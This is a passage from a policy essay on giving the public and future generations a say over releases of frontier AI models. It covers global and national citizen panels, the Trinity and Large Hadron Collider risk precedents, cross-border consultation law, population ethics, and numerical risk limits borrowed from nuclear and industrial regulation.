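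The principle does not determine how much say each person gets. A common proposal is to give people power in proportion to their stakes. Everyone would lose their life in human extinction, so everyone would get a roughly equal say over that risk. In a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred, people in countries with few hospitals would have more at stake than Americans, so they would get more say.

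The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. A ruling on a release binds the developer and others under American law, but not people in Lagos. An American panel would therefore nearly satisfy this principle, though foreign firms that must follow American export controls might claim a place.

People who prefer the narrower principle can argue that a country owes foreigners protection or compensation for the harm it does them, but not votes. Goodin himself treats compensation as a fallback where giving everyone a vote is impractical. Compensation works tolerably for scams and hacks, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the all-affected principle is the better guide on catastrophic risk.

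### Four ways to include foreigners

The cheapest design is a national panel instructed to weigh the interests of foreigners as heavily as those of citizens. A legislature could write this instruction into the statute, and organizers could call foreign witnesses and show members the worldwide figures. But no foreigner would have a vote, and members would have to guess how people in Nigeria or Indonesia weigh faster medical progress against a small chance of disaster. They may guess badly, or give their fellow citizens more weight without noticing.

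Reserving seats for foreigners would give people in other countries some representation. But if they held 20 of 100 seats, 96% of humanity would have a fifth of the votes, and the 80 Americans could approve a release that every foreign member opposed. Requiring a majority within each group would prevent this, but it would also let 10 foreigners block a release. An evenly split group of 20 has a margin of error of 22 points, so its vote would be an imprecise measure of opinion abroad. Few members of Congress would want to explain to American voters why foreigners could stop an American company.

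Parallel national panels would avoid that argument, since each country would choose its own members and hear the evidence in its own language. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, sketched a looser version in *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), with local dialogues that follow a common framework and a global report that combines their findings. A release decision would need a rule for combining the panels' verdicts. If the rule required unanimity, and ten independent panels each had a 0.8 chance of approving a release, the chance of approval would be only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though most of the panels would probably support it.

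| Chance that each panel says yes | All ten say yes | At least seven say yes | At least one says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Practically zero | 0.1% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 17% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 88% | Practically 100% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% | Practically 100% |

Real panels would not be independent. If they all heard the same experts, they would tend to agree, so the chance of unanimity would be higher than these figures. A seven-of-ten rule is more workable, but it lets seven countries impose a risk on the other three.

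A single global panel comes closest to satisfying the all-affected principle. If 100 seats were allocated by population, about 18 members would be Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American. Such a panel would need interpreters for dozens of languages, and members from countries that punish dissent might not speak freely. It would also have the least power to enforce a verdict, because no state would back it.

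### Why one country's refusal may protect nobody

One country's approval of a dangerous model can put people everywhere at risk, and its refusal protects nobody if another country releases an equally dangerous one. The last column of the table shows how serious this problem can become. If ten countries could each release such a model and each country's panel had only a 20% chance of approving it, there would be an 89% chance that at least one approved. The most permissive panel would in effect decide for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. It helps that only the United States and China matter much at present, but two panels that each had a 50% chance of approving would still produce at least one approval 75% of the time.

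A refusal does delay the danger somewhat. The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones and may depend on them. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. If the agencies are right, withholding an American model also slows developers who would copy it. A panel should therefore ask how long its refusal would delay the danger and what anyone would do with the extra time.

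### The case for a global assembly

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies still cannot slow down on their own. Each lab is racing its rivals, and American labs and officials defend that race by saying China would win if they slowed. Ending the race between countries would remove that excuse.

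They compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and gives it up only for fear that someone else will leave. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for a temporary lead.

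Some invented payoffs show why trust matters. Suppose a country gets 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it slows down, it gets 4 if its rival also slows down and 0 if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it beats racing only when p is above 75%. The two countries can therefore cooperate without being forced to if each has good enough evidence that the other will slow down.

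Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have started on verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs engage these evaluators and write the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

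Choosing the assembly's members by lottery would prevent the US and Chinese governments from filling it with loyalists. But the members could not verify for themselves whether a data center in Inner Mongolia or Texas was training a forbidden model, so they would have to rely on inspectors' reports. An assembly is better suited to setting the thresholds, which would at least stop AI labs from setting the standard for their own inspections.

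### Whether Washington or Beijing would listen

The argument also depends on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If the payoff for racing while the rival slows down were 5 instead, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that China had slowed down would then give Washington a reason to speed up.

President Trump seems to see AI as a race to be won, and answered Amodei's call by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering, partly because he wanted the United States to keep denying China advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. If China slowed down under those restrictions, it might lock itself into second place.

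China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Governments that fear accidents may want assurance, but Washington and Beijing set up this channel between themselves and gave citizens no part in it.

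Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a consultation that ends in a global assembly. The assembly would have no army, courts or money with which to make the United States or China heed it. Landemore compares its result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and states would lose reputation by flouting it. She adds that a state that refused to take part could lose joint safety research and favorable access to chips. This might worry a European government, but it's a weak threat to the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, and to China, which already lives with American restrictions.

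China might send people to a UN assembly because it presents itself as a champion of international cooperation. But it has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization that 29 countries signed up to in July. It is doubtful that China would let a lottery pick its citizens and then let them criticize it in public. American politicians have more to fear from their own voters. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) found that between 55% and 77% of American adults in five polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If a global assembly reached the same conclusion, those voters could cite it, but without their pressure Washington could ignore it.

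### The 2021 Global Assembly and the Citizens' Track

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis showed that a global panel is at least possible to run. It brought together 100 people for 68 hours of online sessions between October and December. Organizers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local organizations near each place found several candidates, and a second lottery chose one from each group so that the assembly roughly matched the world's population. This method reached people who are on no address list, but it depended on how widely each local organization searched.

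Members spoke through interpreters, who had to wait for each speaker to pause. English was the common language, so English speakers had easier access to information. An evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues (2023) also found that the framing may have steered members toward cutting emissions rather than adapting to climate change, which may have favored richer people. On an AI panel, a briefing about extinction could similarly draw attention away from the concerns of members who care more about work or access to technology.

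The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November. The UN secretary-general praised the project, but the negotiators did not have to respond, and the evaluators found that the assembly had little influence on them. The assembly reached L1 at most on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

Campaigners launched a similar effort on AI, the Citizens' Track on AI, in July 2026 beside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It draws on a citizens' track for climate that began at the 2025 UN climate summit. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the bodies that govern AI to create "docking points", set occasions to hear and respond to the conclusions of panels around the world. The plan is for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It had no dedicated budget at the end of July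 2026, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026).

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue. The United States took part only at working level. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement. The closest of these to citizen panels is a call to involve many kinds of stakeholder. The dialogue cannot approve or block a model, and its mandate covers only one more meeting. The Citizens' Track could usefully teach organizers how to run panels in many countries, but the dialogue it is trying to connect to may not exist after May.

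The consultation before Geneva gave one reason to ask citizens as well as their governments. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building up their countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Those groups were organizations that chose to write in, so this shows only that a government's priorities may differ from its people's.

### Two earlier gambles with the whole world

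Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reached the same conclusion but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

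Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Bethe later denied that the danger was ever a matter of probabilities. If Compton's figure is genuine, one official secretly set the acceptable risk for all humanity. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit would have allowed up to 7,000 expected deaths. The scientists could hardly have consulted the world without telling Germany and Japan about the bomb, but the people exposed to the risk still had not consented to it.

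Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create black holes or strange matter that would consume the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, answered to 20 European governments at the time, and nobody consulted the rest of the world. CERN asked physicists for safety reviews in 2003 and 2008 and published both. The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, in collisions with more energy than the collider's, without destroying them. Opponents sued in several countries and lost.

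The physicists were very probably right, though an earlier paper had defended similar experiments with a weaker argument, that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that with 6 billion people alive, this limit still allowed 120 expected deaths. AI developers have a weaker case for safety than CERN because frontier models have no natural precedent going back billions of years.

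### What the law on cross-border harm requires

International environmental law already deals with countries that endanger their neighbors. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state that plans a listed project, such as a nuclear plant or an oil refinery, must notify any member country that the project is likely to harm significantly. The state must also share an environmental assessment and consult that country's government. People in the affected area must get the same chance to comment as people at home. The state must take due account of the comments, but it makes the final decision.

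Governments must take these steps even when the probability of harm is low. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified its neighbors about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant because a severe accident could do significant harm abroad, but construction went ahead. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to properly notify Argentina about a pulp mill on a river the two countries share, but it let the mill keep running.

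None of this clearly covers a frontier release. AI models are not on the convention's list, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. The UN's International Law Commission drafted broader rules in 2001 that explicitly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. But those rules are not a treaty and apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". They might cover a model that helps someone make a virus, but probably not one that empties foreign bank accounts.

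A country could write the Espoo procedure into the statute that creates its panel, without waiting for a treaty. The government would notify other countries when a release was up for decision, translate the public evidence, and give foreign governments and citizens time to comment. The panel would have to publish its answer to each serious objection before it voted. If another country had its own panel, the two panels could hear the same witnesses and exchange their reasons. Foreigners would be heard but could not veto a release. This falls well short of the all-affected principle, but it is more than either CERN or the Trinity scientists offered them.

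## Speaking for future generations

A Kenyan who objects to an American release can write to the panel, but people who are not yet born can't write, vote or sue. The political scientist Maija Setälä notes in *Inclusion, Participation and Future Generations* (2022) that democratic decisions exclude future generations by definition, because those generations do not exist. Yet future generations have a strong claim to be heard on Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle, since a release that might cause human extinction could affect everyone who would otherwise be born later.

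Extinction differs from other long-lasting harms because it leaves no later generations to be bound by the decision or to complain about it. If buried nuclear waste poisons somebody in the year 5000, that person has a complaint against whoever buried it. Some jurors in South Australia's 2016 juries on nuclear waste denied that they had any right to bind later generations. A permanent loss of human control is more like the waste, because people might live under it for centuries.

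### Whether lives that never begin are a loss

On a total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, counting everyone who ever lives, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and never being born is not worse for anybody. On both views, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive. The total view also counts the loss of the happy lives that would have followed, so a panel's verdict can depend on which view it takes.

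Two panels could agree on every fact about a release and still reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they count future people. Suppose a release would save 20 million living people from fatal diseases but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive now, that risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so a panel that counts only living people should approve the release. If another 100 billion people would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected loss rises to 108 million lives, and a panel that counts future people equally should refuse.

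At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 100 billion people would be born in under 800 years. John and MacAskill point out in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that humans would have hundreds of thousands of years left if they lasted only as long as a typical species. In 2013, Nick Bostrom gave what he called a conservative estimate of at least 10 million billion future lives.

| Who counts | Expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 risk | Highest risk that saving 20 million lives would justify |
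|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 8 million lives | 1 in 400 |
| Also 100 billion future people | 108 million lives | About 1 in 5,400 |
| Also 10 million billion future people | About 10 trillion lives | 1 in 500 million |

No safety test could show that a frontier model meets the limit in the last row, so a panel that accepted Bostrom's number and the total view would reject nearly any model that might cause extinction.

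A panel's verdict affects who will exist, which makes it hard for members to defer to the level of risk future people would accept. A powerful new technology changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive are entirely different from those who would have lived without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) argues that this problem undermines the case for taking future people's attitudes to risk into account. Members can still ask whether future people's lives would be good.

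### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might one day save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He takes the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

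(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Under the formula, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is slightly better than 40 years for certain, and few people would take that bet. The formula also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is 58, so he has more to gain than most people from a cure for aging. But he calls the case for speed abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favors a longer wait, but added that concern for aging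 parents favors a shorter one. A panel that counts only the interests of living people may still give the future some weight, because those people care about it.

The same arithmetic works for a single release. If a model would prevent every death from the day it came out, and a delay would remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, the delay would be worth up to 47 days for people alive now (8 million expected deaths ÷ 170,000 deaths a day). Counting 100 billion future people as well raises that to 635 days. A model is unlikely to prevent every death. If it prevented 1% of them, the figures would be 13 years and 174 years. The result depends heavily on the estimated benefit, which developers have a motive to inflate, so the panel needs an independent estimate.

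Delay can also harm future people. Suppose engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, and safe, advanced AI would remove them. Waiting ten years would then add about a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, as much as the release itself. Even someone who holds the total view should therefore consider the other risks during a delay.

### How people judge extinction

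Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed, or between 80% and 100% killed.

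With 8 billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore pick the first, but someone who thinks that survivors could rebuild and that the future matters enough should pick the second. The researchers call picking the second "finding extinction uniquely bad". Other participants read altered versions of the scenario. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

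| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity enjoys a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility version gives weaker support, because its effect in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance. The reminder had a large effect, but it was in bold type, and participants may have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted.

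A few sentences in a panel's briefing could therefore change many votes. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because members may then overlook that humanity might recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. The briefing should state that fact. A future without war or sadness is only a forecast, so members should hear it alongside grimmer ones. Organizers could also ask the 80% and 100% question before and after the briefing and publish both results.

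The choice of witnesses matters too. Schubert and colleagues posed the basic version of their question to people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who gave the usual ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Some experts who testify about catastrophic risk will probably come from this group, so panel members should know that such witnesses may differ from most of the public in values as well as knowledge.

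The same team ran the replications with American and Oxford samples, and nobody else appears to have published a repeat of the 80% and 100% comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of three surveys, between 66% and 70% said extinction within a century would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median Chinese participant gave figures of 15% and 40%. In another of the surveys, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

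Brief training did little to change these priorities. One group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its size, but gave preventing extinction no higher priority than people who had no training. They may have been insensitive to numbers, as is common in judgments of risk, or they may have had reasons that the calculation didn't include. The questions were also about what governments should work on, so someone could put hospitals first and still think a company should not be allowed to add a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone.

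Other experiments suggest that few panel members will hold a strict person-affecting view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found in nine studies with 5,776 participants that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. People may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al.), participants preferred a population of 1 million at a time for 300,000 years to a larger population that lasted for less time.

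### Members who speak as people of the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo conceived a method called Future Design in 2012. It aims to make people more willing to represent future generations, for example by having them play an "imaginary future generation" (Nakagawa, *Praxis of Future Design*, 2024). The magazine Atmos traces the idea to Indigenous traditions of considering the next seven generations in major decisions.

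In *Negotiating with the Future*, Saijo and three colleagues tested the effect of giving one member of a group the job of speaking for later generations. Small groups took turns as successive generations in a laboratory game, and each chose between a larger payment that left less for the groups after it and a smaller, sustainable one. Sixty percent of groups with such a member chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without one. This is a big effect, but the later generations were other participants, and the stakes were small sums of money.

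The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method in 2015 to plan for 2060, according to the Future Design Research Center in Kyoto. Some residents spoke as themselves and others as the town's residents in 2060. The two sides debated each other after months of separate discussion. The groups that spoke from the future had set markedly different goals from the other groups. Researchers have since tried the method with municipal officials, for example in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025).

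In *For the Sake of the Future*, Kulha and colleagues (2021) object that the Yahaba study had very few participants and was not an experiment. They ran a randomized trial at a four-hour online citizens' assembly in Satakunta, a Finnish region that was planning for 2050. Organizers wrote to 6,000 residents, and 55 took part, in ten small groups. Five groups first listened to a recording that asked them to picture their region in 2050 and imagine the news and conversations there. The other five went straight into the discussion.

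Before and after the discussion, members rated whether planners should put current or future inhabitants first, on a scale from 0 (current) to 10 (future). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55, which is unlikely to be chance. But it didn't rise significantly more in the groups that imagined 2050, and those groups found it no easier to take future people's perspective. No comparison group skipped the discussion, so part of the rise could come from reading the briefing or answering the same question twice.

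In a harder question, members chose how to divide protection from 30 destructive floods between this generation and the next. The options were 20 and 10, 10 and 20, or none and 30. Neither the discussion nor the recording significantly changed their answers, though with about 27 people in each half, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Still, members became more generous to the future in principle, but not detectably so when it meant less protection for their own generation. A panel on AI would also have to decide how much its own generation should give up for later ones.

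Future Design has a bigger problem when the danger is extinction, because participants who speak as residents of 2060 assume that people survive until then. The exercise therefore leaves out the outcome that the panel most needs to consider. Organizers could have one group speak from a 2060 in which the panel approved the model and another from one in which it refused, and leave some chairs empty to represent a 2060 in which everyone died. But the organizers would be choosing what each future looks like, and nobody from any of those futures has authorized the people who speak for it.

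### Advocates, commissioners and futures assemblies

A simpler method is to appoint an advocate who questions witnesses and argues for future people, much as a court appoints a guardian to speak for a small child. The advocate's authority comes from the organizers, or from the legislature if the statute creates the post. A child may grow up and complain about a bad guardian, but future people can never instruct or dismiss their advocate. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, expects the representation of future generations to remain inadequate.

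An advocate for future generations would also have to decide what future people want. One who holds the total view, that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, would stress the billions of lives that might never begin. Another might stress the people in 2080 who would die of diseases that AI could have cured. Appointing an advocate for each position would make the disagreement visible to the panel. Neither advocate should have a vote, because neither has a better claim than a panel member to know what future people want.

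A 2015 act gave Wales a permanent office to speak for future generations, the Future Generations Commissioner. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations, which the bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to or choose another course. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019, but its leader cited the cost and the environmental damage, and Howe had no power to block the road.

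A commissioner for future generations could publish an opinion on every release before the panel votes and require a written reply. She would develop expertise that panel members, who serve only once, don't have time to build. But her authority comes from the present government, which also controls her budget and may want the tax revenue and military advantages of AI. Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace the first commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary made its commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012.

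John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly, a citizens' assembly with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. Harris's *Summary* lists it as one of four reforms they recommend, along with research institutes inside government and statements of how new policies would affect future generations. A legislature would authorize the assembly, and a lottery would choose its members. The assembly could operate alongside an AI panel, or the panel's own statute could include the same mandate.

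Members of a futures assembly would still belong to the present generation. The flood question in Satakunta gives some reason to doubt that they would put later people first, though nobody there had a formal duty to do so. An assembly that took such a duty very seriously might instead favor later people too much. If it accepted Bostrom's estimate of future lives, it could demand almost any sacrifice from living people for a tiny reduction in risk. The mandate should therefore specify how much weight future lives get, and elected legislators should have to vote on that number.

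In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John proposes youth assemblies that later generations would hold accountable for their decisions. This would give members a reason to care how those decisions turn out, and it might work well for pensions or flood defenses. But it creates a bad incentive when the risk is extinction. If a panel approves a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, later generations will exist to judge it only if the gamble pays off. They would probably thank the panel for the new medicines, and they might blame a more cautious panel for delaying them.

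## Choosing between a risk limit and a verdict on each release

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A panel asked to approve the release has to judge how useful that help is, how often the safeguards fail, how many people might try, and whether the model's benefits are worth the remaining danger. Only the last question is about values, but members answer all four with one vote. If they refuse, the vote doesn't show whether they distrusted the tests or believed them and found the danger too great. A panel that sets a risk limit answers only the question about values, and does so before any particular company has a product awaiting approval.

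This separation makes it harder for a panel to weigh a model's benefits, which affect how much risk its members will tolerate. A sign-off panel can look at what the model does, while a panel setting a criterion has to imagine the benefits. Members might accept more risk from a model that designs cancer drugs than from one that makes slightly better videos, but a single risk limit would apply equally to both.

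An essay on citizens' assemblies and AI separates four tasks they might take on: stating society's values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing emergency responses, and reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. It would leave the first and last to citizens. Specialists would diagnose incidents, because that takes speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials would choose emergency responses within limits an assembly had set beforehand. Approving a release doesn't fit any of the four tasks, because it combines stating values with interpreting test results, which is close to diagnosis. The essay's reasons for not having citizens diagnose incidents therefore also count against having them approve releases, though less heavily, because a release, unlike an accident, can be postponed.

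### Risk limits for nuclear power

Britain adopted explicit risk limits after a dispute about one power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The regulator published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

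The revised edition sorts risks into three bands. No member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant, about the average risk of dying in traffic. Below about 1 in a million, the operator need not pay for further improvements. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Officials based the upper limit on accident statistics for the riskiest ordinary jobs, which carried about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death. They judged that the public should bear at most a tenth of that risk.

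The public had a small part in this. The regulator asked for comments by May 6, 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, and 24 organizations and individuals replied, according to a later entry. A public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point had more effect. Michael Barnes, who led it, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. The regulator kept 1 in 10,000 for industry as a whole but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Examining a real project had led to a stricter general standard, which is some evidence against having citizens set limits without seeing a case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, still bases its decisions on this framework.

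In the United States, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set safety goals for nuclear reactors. The commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* says a committee of reactor experts drafted the first numerical goals in 1980. The commission then held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities, published a draft for comment in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983 and adopted its final goals in 1986.

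The commission began with a goal stated in words, that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and then turned it into numbers. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The risk from other accidents was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year. Many industry commenters preferred 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk and fits the original wording almost as well, so whoever chooses the number makes much of the decision.

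Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the goals were not a regulation. They still influenced which safety improvements the agency required at existing plants. The goals also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. A similar exclusion for AI would leave out deliberate misuse of models, which is one of the main worries.

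### Limits by number of deaths

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people. Some regulators therefore also limit how often accidents of each size may happen. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general rule:

yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people ≤ C / N^α

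C sets how strict the rule is overall, and α sets how much stricter it gets as accidents get larger. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Netherlands uses an α of 2 for hazardous industrial sites, so such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. With the Dutch C of 0.001, a site may have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing ten or more people, but only a 1 in a billion chance of killing a thousand or more.

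Citizens could reasonably debate α, because it expresses how much worse it is for many people to die together than separately. But a panel should not simply extend the Dutch rule to human extinction. For 8 billion deaths, the rule would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 64 billion trillion, which is too small for any safety test to verify. The panel would have to set a separate limit for extinction.

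The right C also depends on how many sites there are. A Dutch committee on flood defenses proposed starting with a limit for the whole country and dividing it:

C = (β × 100 / (k × √n))²

Here n is the number of sites, β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from, and k is higher the more society wants to avoid large accidents. With β at 0.03, k at 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the figure for Dutch industrial sites. Doubling the number of sites would halve C. The committee based its national limit on accident statistics, assuming that these reflect the risks society has chosen to accept, and did not ask the public. Accident statistics are weak evidence of consent, since people may put up with dangerous roads because they have no other way to get to work.

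Britain held a public consultation on the risk of industrial accidents killing multiple people near the sites. A group of academics, industry specialists and officials then advised on the technical questions the consultation raised, with the Health and Safety Executive's *Societal Risk* as their briefing.

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. Engineering alone is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold difference, so there is room for citizens to choose. But experts and officials wrote all of these limits. The limits are evidence that regulators can apply a numerical limit, but not that a citizen panel would choose a good one.

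### Turning a limit into a test for AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. Once someone has set the limit, analysts build a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm. They use it to work out how capable an AI model can become before its risk exceeds the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Testers then only have to measure the capability.

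To take invented figures, suppose a panel sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for an AI-assisted pandemic. Analysts estimate that 50 people a year would try to make a pathogen with the model's help, that 1 in 100 of them would get past its safeguards, and that 1 in 500 of those would succeed:

50 × 1/100 × 1/500 = 1/1,000

This is ten times the limit. The developer could improve the safeguards until only 1 in 1,000 people got past them, or it could release only models whose help gives a person at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, which would be the capability threshold. The citizens chose the limit, and the analysts estimated the other numbers.

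The strictness of a limit also depends on what it covers. American regulators once set three limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total was about the same, but anyone who compared only one of the old limits with the new one would have thought the old rules more than three times as strict. A panel that sets separate limits for pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control should therefore see their sum.

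A risk limit also needs a period and a baseline. A yearly limit is convenient, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm might fall outside the year counted. The baseline is harder to settle, because if every developer counts only the risk its model adds to that of its rivals' models, each can claim to add almost nothing while the total risk keeps rising.

The panel must also decide which harms count. The Fukushima accident of 2011 drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, and a safety goal that counts only deaths from radiation would leave out most of that harm. A limit on deaths from AI would likewise leave out a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody at first.

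### Thresholds for AI so far

The European Union's code of practice calls for a risk criterion but lets companies set it. The second draft, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), had developers state when they would stop because they could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. Under the final version of July 2025, signatories define measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and add a safety margin. They go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. A numerical limit set by a panel could replace that judgment without much change to the rest of the procedure.

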